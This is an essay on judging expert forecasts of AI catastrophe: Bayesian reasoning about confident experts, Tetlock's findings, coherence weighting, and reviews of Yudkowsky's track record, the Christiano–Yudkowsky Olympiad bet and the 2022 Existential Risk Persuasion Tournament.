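Some of the views that Garfinkel called overconfident in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* may turn out to be right. For example, Yudkowsky remembers putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thought the arguments of that time had gaps too large to justify such a high credence, regardless of how AI turns out. The grantmaker can't assess those arguments, but she can ask how often good and bad forecasters make such confident statements.

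### When 99% is less convincing than 70%

Suppose experts are either calibrated or dramatic, and the grantmaker thinks the one she is listening to is probably calibrated. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Calibrated expert | Dramatic expert |
|---|---|---|
| Her credence that the expert is of this type | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| How often this type says 99% on such questions | 5% | 50% |
| How often this type says 70% | 10% | 5% |
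| How often the event happens after a 99% | 99% | 30% |
| How often the event happens after a 70% | 70% | 30% |

Before the expert answers, the chance that the expert is calibrated and will say 99% is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and the chance that the expert is dramatic and will say 99% is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the expert does say 99%, her credence that the expert is calibrated falls from 0.7 to 0.035 ÷ 0.185, or about 0.19. Her credence in the event becomes 0.19 × 0.99 + 0.81 × 0.30, or about 43%.

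If the expert says 70%, the two chances are 0.07 and 0.015. Her credence that the expert is calibrated rises to 0.82, and her credence in the event is 0.82 × 0.70 + 0.18 × 0.30, or about 63%. The higher forecast leaves her less convinced that the event will happen. (This breaks Total Trust, but she has no reason to follow that rule with an expert who may well be of the dramatic type.)

The 43% already accounts for her doubts about the expert, so she shouldn't discount it again. If her figures for the two types come from other questions, she also reached it without using her own opinions about AI, as Christensen's independence principle requires.

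The reversal depends on her inputs. With the others held fixed, it disappears if any one of these is true:

- The dramatic expert says 99% on fewer than about 13% of questions.
- More than about 61% of the dramatic expert's predictions come true.
- She starts out more than about 93% sure that the expert is calibrated.

An extreme credence can also come from an unusual starting point. If the expert at 99% began at 80% and the one at 5% began at 0.2%, each has found evidence that multiplied the odds of catastrophe by about 25. They may agree on nearly all the evidence and weigh it equally well. One of the starting points may still be foolish, but the grantmaker can't tell from the final figures whether the experts disagree about the evidence or only about the starting point.

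### How accurate confident experts are

The best-known test of confident experts is Tetlock's study of political forecasting, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked economists, political scientists, journalists and others to predict, for example, whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, 284 experts made 82,361 predictions. About 27% of the events they called sure things did not happen, and about 15% of those they gave little or no chance did. Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time.

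That is serious overconfidence, but milder than the dramatic expert's. If 73% of the dramatic expert's predictions came true, the grantmaker's credence would be 78% after hearing 99% and 71% after hearing 70%. She would still trust the expert less after hearing 99%, but her credence would no longer be lower than after hearing 70%. The 73% is an average over all Tetlock's experts, so the worst presumably did worse. Forecasts of unprecedented catastrophe also probably come true less often than forecasts about inflation, and even 30% may be too high an estimate for them.

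Tetlock found that experts' confidence was linked to their style of thinking. He and the writer Dan Gardner describe two overlapping groups in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). "Hedgehogs" explained many events with one big idea and were far more likely to call something certain or impossible. "Foxes" drew on many ideas and often said "maybe". The hedgehogs' predictions were less accurate than random guessing, while the foxes' were modestly more accurate. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog summary of the data, adds that famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones and moderates did somewhat better than extremists, but style had the strongest link with accuracy. Since confidence was only one part of the style, the study gives less reason to distrust a near-certain answer from someone who otherwise reasons like a fox than from a hedgehog.

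In a later paper, *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and his colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. Tetlock also told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs would be over-represented among the experts who made the most spectacularly far-sighted predictions of the previous 50 years, even though their average record was worse. This fits Ngo's view that people who break new ground will have mixed records. Garfinkel answered, in his reflections after the 2022 debate, that one way to be early is to be too confident. A funder looking for neglected dangers should listen to hedgehogs, but one who needs a probability shouldn't take theirs at face value.

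Among AI forecasters, confidence can be a good sign. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven versions of AI language models on football matches. Each gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and separately rated its overall confidence. The most likely result according to the model was the actual one 49.8% of the time in the least confident group of forecasts and 73.1% of the time in the most confident. The average Brier score improved from 0.620 to 0.423. (These scores are higher than those for yes-or-no questions because each match has three possible results.)

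The researchers ranked each model's confidence against its own usual level, because models use the scale differently. Their result therefore helps someone decide which of a forecaster's predictions to rely on, while Tetlock's helps them choose between forecasters. Human experts may also be more accurate when they are unusually sure, even if experts who are usually sure are less accurate than cautious ones. The grantmaker should find out how often her expert says 99%. Someone who says it about AI and almost nothing else is less likely to be the dramatic type than someone who says it in half of their predictions.

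### Who gets heard

Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that experts who want media attention should be strident and claim to know more than they do. A programme will pick a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia over one who expects no major change. He added that the confident pundits the media prefer are, on average, worse forecasters.

Institutions that pay for forecasts don't necessarily correct for this. Gardner and Tetlock write that most companies and governments spend little or nothing on checking whether the forecasts they buy are accurate. During the Second World War, Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate in economics, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes". These observations are about broadcasters and institutions, and don't establish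 how much individual listeners reward confidence.

The experts the grantmaker has heard of are therefore not a random sample. If dramatic experts are twice as likely as calibrated ones to become well known, her credence that a well-known expert is calibrated should start at 0.54 instead of 0.7, and hearing 99% would leave her at 37% instead of 43%. She should make this adjustment only if the expert is well known for something besides the 99%. If the figure alone made the expert famous, a calibrated expert who said 99% would have become just as famous, so adjusting for fame would count the 99% twice.

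### When near-certainty is justified

Good forecasters are nearly always sure of their answers to some kinds of questions. A calibrated astronomer might say 99% or more on 90% of questions about whether an eclipse will happen on the expected date. If the dramatic expert still says 99% or more on half of them, hearing that answer should raise the grantmaker's credence that the expert is calibrated from 0.7 to 0.81. A cautious answer would count against the expert. If calibrated astronomers say 70% on only 1% of such questions and dramatic ones say it on 5%, hearing 70% should lower her credence from 0.7 to 0.32.

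Near-certainty can also be justified when someone has several independent reasons. If people start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that justifies 70%, the combined evidence of three of them justifies 93%, and that of six justifies more than 99%. In the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, Tetlock's team used an "extremizing" algorithm, which moves the average of many forecasts further from 50% because each forecaster knows things the others don't. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock called the algorithm one of four big drivers of the team's performance.

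One expert could have found all six pieces of evidence. The grantmaker can ask an expert whose credence is 99% what their separate reasons are and whether some would still hold if others were wrong. If the reasons all depend on the assumption that AI will improve suddenly, they amount to little more than one reason.

### Experts who say the risk is near zero

The same test applies to an expert who says that AI poses almost no risk. A credence of 1% in a catastrophe is a credence of 99% that there won't be one, so a low figure isn't necessarily modest, though people sometimes treat it that way. But distance from 50% is a poor measure of overconfidence. A 55% credence that a particular lottery ticket will win is wildly overconfident, while a credence of one in ten million may be exactly right.

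Most imagined disasters never happen, so good forecasters often give figures near zero. Suppose a calibrated expert says 0.1% for 60% of proposed unprecedented disasters. A dismissive expert says 0.1% for 95% of them, and 2% of the disasters this expert rates at 0.1% do happen. If the grantmaker starts with a credence of 0.7 that an expert is calibrated, hearing 0.1% lowers it only to 0.60. But her credence in the disaster should be about 0.9%, nearly nine times the expert's figure. Almost all of that 0.9% comes from the possibility that the expert dismisses nearly everything. She therefore has good reason not to adopt the expert's figure, even though it gives her little reason to think worse of the expert.

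Tetlock's 15% is much too high as an estimate of the dismissive expert's error rate on human extinction, because he asked about more ordinary events. The evidence on the speed of AI progress is more direct. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the results were at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. This is reason to be wary of anyone who gives almost no chance to rapid progress. It is much weaker evidence against near-zero estimates of catastrophe, since AI could advance quickly without causing one.

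### Whether the credences fit together

Probabilistic coherence is obedience to the laws of probability, for example the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. An expert who gives 40% to AGI by 2030 and 20% to AGI by 2035 is incoherent, because if it arrives by 2030 it has also arrived by 2035. Changing both figures to 30% would improve the expert's total Brier score whatever happened:

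| What happens | Score for 40% and 20% | Score for 30% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2030 | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |
| AGI arrives between 2030 and 2035 | 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 | 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 |
| AGI does not arrive by 2035 | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |

Predd and colleagues prove in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) that, under any scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent replacement that scores better in every possible circumstance. No such replacement exists for a coherent set. Their *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* gives a method for repairing large sets a few forecasts at a time, improving the Brier score along the way.

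Coherence weighting goes further and treats incoherence as a sign of unreliability. It gives more weight to forecasters whose probabilities fit together. The usual measure of incoherence is the distance between the stated figures and the nearest coherent ones, which here is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. One common formula then sets the expert's weight:

weight = *e*^(−*β* × incoherence)

A perfectly coherent expert gets a weight of 1. The user chooses *β*, which sets the severity of the penalty for incoherence. With *β* at 10, the incoherent expert gets a weight of 0.24, and in a panel of two that expert's share drops from 50% to about 20%. With *β* at 1, it drops only to 46%. To calculate these weights, the grantmaker needs only two or more logically related forecasts from each expert, not past outcomes or an opinion about AI.

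Studies have found that weighting forecasts by coherence can make group forecasts more accurate. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), Predd, Osherson and colleagues developed a way to combine forecasts from people who are incoherent or skip questions, and coherence weighting improved group forecasts about sports and economics. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Wang and colleagues applied a similar method to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US election from about 16,000 people, and it significantly improved accuracy.

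In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski, Olson and colleagues asked 58 students to rate how likely four related statements were to be true on each of 60 general knowledge topics. One set of statements was that Neil Armstrong was the first man to walk on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Thirty students saw the related statements far apart and 28 saw them one after another. Adjusting the answers to make them consistent, and giving more weight to students whose original answers were more consistent, improved accuracy by up to 30% compared with a simple average.

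Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed those data in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* to measure the effect of weighting alone. They repaired everyone's answers first, then compared weighted with unweighted averages. The largest reduction in average error from weighting was 21.4%, in simulated panels of 100 with very strong penalties for incoherence. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the earlier study used squared errors and the later one used absolute errors.

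The researchers got that gain when they weighted people on each topic by their coherence on that same topic. When they used coherence on the other 59 topics instead, the gain was small, and it almost vanished for students who had seen related statements together. So the grantmaker can't learn much about an expert's judgment on AI by checking whether their election forecasts are coherent.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues suggest an explanation. Students who know that Armstrong came first will give coherent answers without trying, even when the statements are far apart, while those who are guessing will probably forget what they said earlier. But people can also be coherent without knowing anything, for example by answering 50% to both a claim and its negation, or by being certain of the wrong answer. An expert who gives doom 99% and survival 1% is coherent, so coherence weighting won't reduce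 the influence of experts with dramatic views. Very strong weighting can even increase it, because it tends to favor answers that are both coherent and certain. In the trivia data, those answers were usually right, but when they were wrong, the errors were large.

The explanation also makes it doubtful that the gains would carry over to forecasts of AI catastrophe. Some students knew who first walked on the moon, but perhaps nobody knows enough about AI catastrophe for that knowledge to keep their answers consistent.

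Other evidence supports coherence as a modest sign of good judgment. In *How generalizable is good judgment* (2017), Mellers, Baker and colleagues gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates problems that tested their reasoning about probability. The superforecasters did at least as well as the others. But most earlier studies had found only weak links between coherence and accuracy.

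Mellers and colleagues also describe the simpler check of asking the same question twice. In a study by Skånér, Strender and Bring, 27 doctors estimated the chance of heart failure in 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. The two estimates differed by more than 10 percentage points in 38% of the repeated cases and by more than 20 points in 13%. If AI experts are no more consistent than these doctors, a 10-point gap between two of them may be no larger than the variation in one expert's own answers.

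The grantmaker could ask an expert, in separate conversations, for the chance of AGI by 2040, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 if AGI arrives by then, and the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040. Answers of 80%, 50% and 10% would be inconsistent, because the first two imply an overall chance of at least 40%. Before she holds this against the expert, she should check that "catastrophe" meant the same thing each time and that the expert hadn't changed their mind between conversations.

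### Lowering the weight or correcting the numbers

Repairing incoherent forecasts always improves the score and requires no information beyond the forecasts themselves. Overconfidence is harder to correct, because moving 99% towards the middle makes the forecast worse if the event happens. The thread under Garfinkel's post contains three proposals for using an expert who seems overconfident:

1. Lower the expert's weight. Ngo took Garfinkel to want less weight on Yudkowsky than on cautious, better-calibrated researchers, though Shah pointed out that Garfinkel had only opposed giving him more.
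2. Correct the numbers and keep the weight. Ngo preferred to adjust for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give the adjusted view significant weight. His reason was that coherent worldviews, by which he meant more than probabilities that add up, are rare.
3. Use the view as stated. Shah was inclined to do this if he had no expertise of his own and had to defer. Ngo replied that neither he nor Garfinkel was proposing it.

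The next table applies the three to the grantmaker's experts at 99% and 5%, starting from equal weights.

| Response | Calculation | Her estimate | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the weight | 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 5% | 24% | How much less reliable the first expert is than the second |
| Correct the number | 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 5% | 45% | How often events happen when the first expert says 99% |
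| Use it as stated | 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 5% | 52% | That the first expert's confidence is justified |

The 85% assumes that the first expert is as overconfident as Tetlock's were. Events they called 90% likely happened 70% of the time, and shrinking the logarithm of the odds in the same proportion turns 99% into 85%. Ngo's own illustration halved the probability, from 90% to 45%. Halving 99% would lower the grantmaker's estimate to 27%, close to the result of lowering the weight. Unless she knows roughly how overconfident the expert is, the correction is as much a guess as the 0.2.

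When a listener knows how often a forecaster is right, correcting the forecaster's credences can work much better than weighting them by score. Consider a forecaster who always says 99% and is right 75% of the time, and another who always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Their average Brier scores are 0.245 and 0.24, so someone who set weights by score would give the second slightly more weight. But if the listener treats each 99% as 75%, the first forecaster's score improves to 0.19. Ngo made a similar point when he warned against naively converting measures of calibration into deference weights.

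Correction works only if the expert is right more often at some stated credences than at others. The dramatic expert in the first example is right 30% of the time whether the stated credence is 99% or 70%, so the listener corrects both to 30% and learns nothing from which one she heard. The grantmaker would need to see the expert's scores on resolved forecasts to tell such a person from one who is merely too confident.

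She should also avoid correcting an expert's number for overconfidence and then giving the expert less weight for the same overconfidence. That would count one fault twice and bring her estimate to 21%. She can still lower the weight for a different fault, such as ignorance of the subject. The third response is hardest to defend when an expert says 99%, given how often Tetlock's experts were wrong about outcomes they called certain.

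Ngo doubted that any of this would change many decisions. He imagined a project whose value depended on whether Yudkowsky was right about a few key claims, which Yudkowsky thought 90% likely and everyone else thought 10% likely. Halving Yudkowsky's figure and giving him 30% of the weight yields 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. The project then looks about twice as good as everyone else thinks it is, and Ngo considered a factor of two negligible compared with the other uncertainties in funding AI alignment. Shah thought this was a crazy way to estimate cost-effectiveness, because it leaves out experts' disagreements about how useful an action is, which can also span orders of magnitude.

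For the pandemic grant, the effect of an expert saying 99.99% instead of 99% depends on how much weight the grantmaker already gives that expert. If she gives the expert half the weight, her estimate of the risk rises from 52% to 52.5%, and the grant's long-run value hardly changes. If she defers to the expert completely, that value drops by a factor of 100.

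## Past credences checked against events

An expert's old forecasts are the least circular evidence the grantmaker can use. If an expert said in 2021 that something would happen by 2025, the grantmaker can now look up whether it did, and people who disagree about AI risk will usually agree on the answer. She doesn't have to compare the expert's credence with her own, so she follows Christensen's independence principle without effort. Her own opinions can still affect her assessment through her choice of which forecasts to check.

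### How much one result can teach

Suppose an expert is 99% confident in a claim, and the grantmaker thinks the expert is either calibrated, so that 99% of such claims come true, or right only half the time. A calibrated expert would be wrong 1% of the time and the other kind 50% of the time, so a miss is 50-to-1 evidence that the expert is right only half the time. A hit is only about 2-to-1 evidence that the expert is calibrated, because the chances of a hit are 99% and 50%. If the grantmaker starts with a credence of 0.7 that the expert is calibrated, she should lower it to 0.04 after a miss or raise it to 0.82 after a hit.

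| Stated credence | A miss favours "right half the time" by | A hit favours "calibrated" by | Hits needed to outweigh one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.7 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 5 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 3 |
| 99% | 50 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 6 |

When calibrated experts say 99%, they are right about 99 times in 100, so a long record will easily show that their confidence was justified. But experts on AI rarely have a long record of claims that events have proved true or false.

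Milder overconfidence is much harder to detect. If ten predictions made with 99% confidence all come true, the evidence favours "calibrated" over "right half the time" by more than 900 to 1, but over "right 90% of the time" by only 2.6 to 1. Yet an expert who is right 90% of the time is wrong ten times as often as they claim.

Someone choosing between two experts who forecast the same event can compare them without assessing their calibration, by dividing the probability one gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave. If one said 80% and the other 20%, and the event happened, the result favours the first by 4 to 1. Multiplying these ratios across several events is valid only if the events are independent, and they may not be. For example, an expert who expects fast progress in AI may get ten forecasts right, or ten wrong, for that one reason.

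### Garfinkel's examples against Yudkowsky

Garfinkel based his case on evidence of this kind. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* separates two predictions he thought had clearly failed from three examples he knew people would dispute.

| Example | Date | Garfinkel's label | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology arrives suddenly, by about 2010, and by default wipes out humanity | 1999 | Fairly clear-cut | Wrong |
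| Yudkowsky's small team builds an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Fairly clear-cut | Wrong |
| A small team with little computing power makes a sudden leap to an AI that transforms the world | 2008 | Disputable | Partly wrong so far, partly open |
| The early arguments for AI risk are close to decisive | Early 2010s | Disputable | Open |
| "Coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about AI from the theory of rational choice, are strong | Mid-2010s | Disputable | No event would settle it |

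The nanotechnology forecast was one reason for founding the institute where Yudkowsky worked. The institute first set out to build a superintelligence quickly, because its founders saw no other way to manage the danger. It also planned a programming language, Flare, and predicted in its documentation that the language would solve problems no other language realistically could. Garfinkel's sixth complaint was that Yudkowsky did not seem to have publicly taken these mistakes into account.

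Neither of the failed predictions came with a probability. Yudkowsky called 2010 his "own guess" for nanotechnology, and said "probably" about the dates for AI. If he meant 70% each time, two misses are about 2.8 times as likely from someone who is right half the time as from someone who is right 70% of the time. If he meant 99%, the same comparison gives a ratio of 2,500. The grantmaker can't tell which is closer to what he meant, and Yudkowsky's later habits don't help her much. One commenter quoted him calling the naming of particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", because he feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. He may be right about that, but other people have little to check when an expert avoids dates and numbers.

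### How Garfinkel chose the examples

Garfinkel said in the post that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought this selection was fair because Yudkowsky already had many admirers and often drew attention to his own successes. After the debate, he explained how he had chosen the examples, and called it a significant oversight that he hadn't done so before. Some years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. When he wrote the post, he used the examples that came to mind first. He then realised he couldn't show they were representative, and labelled them cherry-picked instead of doing a full count.

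How a critic selects past claims greatly affects how much the misses reveal about a forecaster. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who has made 40 independent claims at 90% has a 92% chance of being wrong on at least two, so a critic who goes looking for two misses will probably find them. The critic would almost certainly find two in the record of someone who is right half the time. Finding two misses this way is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely with the worse forecaster as with the calibrated one. If the critic had drawn two claims at random, finding both wrong would be 25 times as likely with the worse forecaster.

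Selective quotation does less to explain misses on claims made with 99% confidence. A calibrated forecaster who makes 40 such claims has only a 6% chance of missing two or more, so even two hand-picked misses would favour the hypothesis that he is right half the time over the hypothesis that he is calibrated, by about 16 to 1. How much the misses count against Yudkowsky therefore depends on how sure he was, which is unclear from the quotations, and on how many other predictions he made. The grantmaker would learn more from a short but complete list, such as every dated forecast he made in one debate.

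### Replies about early work and pioneers

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote the longest reply. He compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's high-school essays, because Yudkowsky was about 20 at the time and had long since disowned his work from those years. Habryka listed some of his own teenage beliefs, including that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. He also pointed out that the passage about building AI by 2010 was presented as only a guess. He objected to the phrase "at each stage of his career" because both clear misses came from the same very early stage.

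Garfinkel doubted that a school essay was a fair comparison. Very few people that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then spend years working on it. He also thought the old forecast resembled the current one too closely to ignore. Another commenter counted the same facts in Yudkowsky's favor, and thought better of a young person who acted on an unusual belief than of one who held it and did nothing. That is a reason to admire his character, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

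Commenters also discussed whether disowning a prediction helps. One said that it doesn't remove the miss from the record. Habryka answered that someone who visibly learns from a mistake is less likely to repeat it, and cited a passage in which Yudkowsky admitted that he had not known about cognitive biases or about putting probability distributions on things. Both points seem right. The miss is evidence about how Yudkowsky forecast in 1999, and it counts against his current forecasts only to the extent that he still has the same habits. Garfinkel's disputed examples were supposed to show that he does, so this part of the argument relies heavily on the weaker items in Garfinkel's list.

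Ngo replied that a mixed record comes with breaking new ground, an argument that can be expressed as a ratio like the others. If 80% of good pioneers and 95% of bad ones have two embarrassing misses behind them, finding two favours "bad" by only 1.2 to 1. Ngo added that hindsight keeps people from realising how many foolish things they would have said in Yudkowsky's place. But his reply justifies making bold claims more than it justifies being confident in them. A pioneer who gives each bold idea a 20% chance can be wrong about four in five of them and still be perfectly calibrated.

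Garfinkel conceded that pioneers deserve somewhat more deference than other people, all else being equal. But he argued that the first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge, years later, of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, while people who were dismissive at first and came round later have at least shown that they can change their minds. His example was the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, who wrote up the lessons of his own early dismissal of AI risk.

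He also kept his view that Yudkowsky's influence is no reason to trust his estimates. He argued that if Yudkowsky had written everything but published nothing, and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads, his beliefs would have been exactly as accurate. A commenter replied that by publishing, Yudkowsky had shown that he knew which ideas were important, and that he had been right. This is a fair point about Yudkowsky's judgment of what matters, but it has less bearing on whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

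Garfinkel still thought that people should discuss influential thinkers' track records in public, and that Yudkowsky's showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The first claim is hard to dispute. The second is plausible, but the two settled examples support it only weakly because they are old and hand-picked.

### The disputed predictions in late 2026

The 2008 prediction comes from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement": a small team finds some deep insights, writes an AI clever enough to rewrite its own code, and sets off an intelligence explosion. Garfinkel took him to mean that AI would have little effect on the world before the explosion. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data.

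Yudkowsky's claim about computing power looks wrong for every leading system so far, since they all depend on enormous data centres. He could still be right about some later system that needs much less hardware. AI also became a large industry well before anything like the sudden leap he predicted. Whether such a leap will happen remains open, since specialists such as Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is in the next few years. If one happens, Yudkowsky will have been right about the speed, though it will probably start in a large company rather than a basement.

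Hanson's record in the debate was also mixed. Garfinkel noted that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project that tried to build intelligence by entering facts by hand and that now looks like a dead end. Habryka wrote that Christiano thought Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad, but later corrected this because Christiano thought Hanson had done better than Yudkowsky on whether progress would be sudden.

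The other two disputed examples concern the strength of arguments, so a listener has to judge the arguments to score them. This brings back the circularity that checking old forecasts was supposed to avoid. Garfinkel said after the debate that he might drop the example about coherence arguments, because Shah and Habryka had shown him a more favourable reading. Similarly, a commenter offered Yudkowsky's certainty about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics as further evidence of overconfidence, and Christiano answered that this was not really a matter of track record, because nothing had happened since to test the claim.

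### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky once made forecasts that avoid most of these problems. In November 2021 they looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle, and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which secondary-school students attempt six problems over two days. Christiano set out their positions in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. The winner of the bet would gain credit as a forecaster.

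Christiano later posted detailed terms for the bet on the page of a related prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours and earn gold without partial credit. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the questions. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which was a looser condition, but the result made the difference unimportant.

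*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that in July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score. OpenAI had not entered officially, and three former medallists graded its proofs. The market had stood at 45% shortly before. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that it then resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed this. Neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem, so Christiano's other forecast did better, but Yudkowsky had given no figure to compare it with.

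The result favours Yudkowsky by 16 to 8, or 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, it would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano had calculated in advance that Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, meaning one doubling of the odds, if an AI won gold, and that he himself would gain an eighth of a bit if none did.

Someone who gave the two men equal weight and took a 2 to 1 result at face value would move to 67% on Yudkowsky and 33% on Christiano. Getting Yudkowsky past 90% would take four independent results of that size. In his post, Christiano at first recommended doubling Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. A commenter objected that this was far too strong and suggested a factor of about 1.05, which would raise Yudkowsky's weight from 50% to 51%. Christiano moved the recommendation to a footnote and agreed that it was unreasonable as a rule for other people.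 The bet compared a few hours of thought by each man on a subject neither had studied carefully, and people already had a lot of other evidence about both of them.

The grantmaker has further reasons to move only a little. Yudkowsky, like Christiano, thought gold was unlikely. Anyone who had said 50% would have beaten him by about 3 to 1 and Christiano by about 6 to 1. One commenter had said 30%, and another believed most people in deep learning would go higher than 16%. She should therefore credit quite a few other people before she treats the bet as a special reason to listen to Yudkowsky. A forecast of 16% also can't show whether he is reliable when he is nearly certain, which is what she most needs to know.

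The choice of question also affected the result. Christiano blamed his low early numbers partly on a tendency to overestimate how hard tasks are in one's own field, and partly on Yudkowsky picking the claim they disagreed about most. Yudkowsky had first named several events that seemed more likely under Christiano's view of the future than under his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends, but these would have taken far longer to settle. If forecasters bet only on questions where they disagree most and the answer comes quickly, their bets are not a fair sample of their opinions.

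The result also depended on luck in which problems were set. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. On that view, a slightly different set of problems could have changed the medal with the same technology.

Christiano did expect to learn something about AI itself. He wrote beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, with smaller changes if the hardest problems remained unsolved. So by the standard he set in advance, the result lends some support to the part of Yudkowsky's 2008 prediction that is still open. Forecasters should write down such numbers early, as Christiano did, so that nobody can accuse them of choosing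 the size of their update after seeing who won.

### The tournament check

A single bet between two people is a tiny sample. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts on 172 questions, and events had settled 38 of them by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated progress on four questions about AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more.

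| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

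The four results are far from independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and scores rose on all of these tests together. Multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes independence. It is safer to treat the results as one surprise, or slightly more than one, which puts the ratio much closer to 2.5 than to 65.

The experts' lead on AI did not extend to the other subjects. Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. On climate technology, superforecasters came closer than experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median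 expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts' success may partly reflect knowledge of AI and partly a general tendency of specialists to expect their own field to move quickly. The grantmaker can't tell from these results how much each contributed. She should give AI experts somewhat more weight than superforecasters on the pace of AI over the next few years, but the case for doing so is weaker than the table alone suggests.

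She should also compare both groups with very simple methods. Both scored far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the gap between any two groups. For questions like these, she would gain more by combining many people's forecasts than by finding the right group to trust.

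### From short-run questions to extinction

None of these results comes from scoring a forecast of extinction. The record of such forecasts can contain only misses, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. It is therefore better to score the earlier steps in the forecast. Yudkowsky's claim about nanotechnology failed at the first step, because the technology did not arrive, and that would have counted against him whatever he thought would follow.

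So the grantmaker has to use a record on one kind of question to judge an expert's credences on another. The two kinds can be very different, as the forecasts of Mikhail Samin, who bet on the Olympiad, show. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2027 above 70%, and he was right. He has also put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 70%. That forecast requires a view of how fast AI is learning mathematics, as the first did, but also views about whether people can control very capable systems, what goals such systems would have, and how governments would respond.

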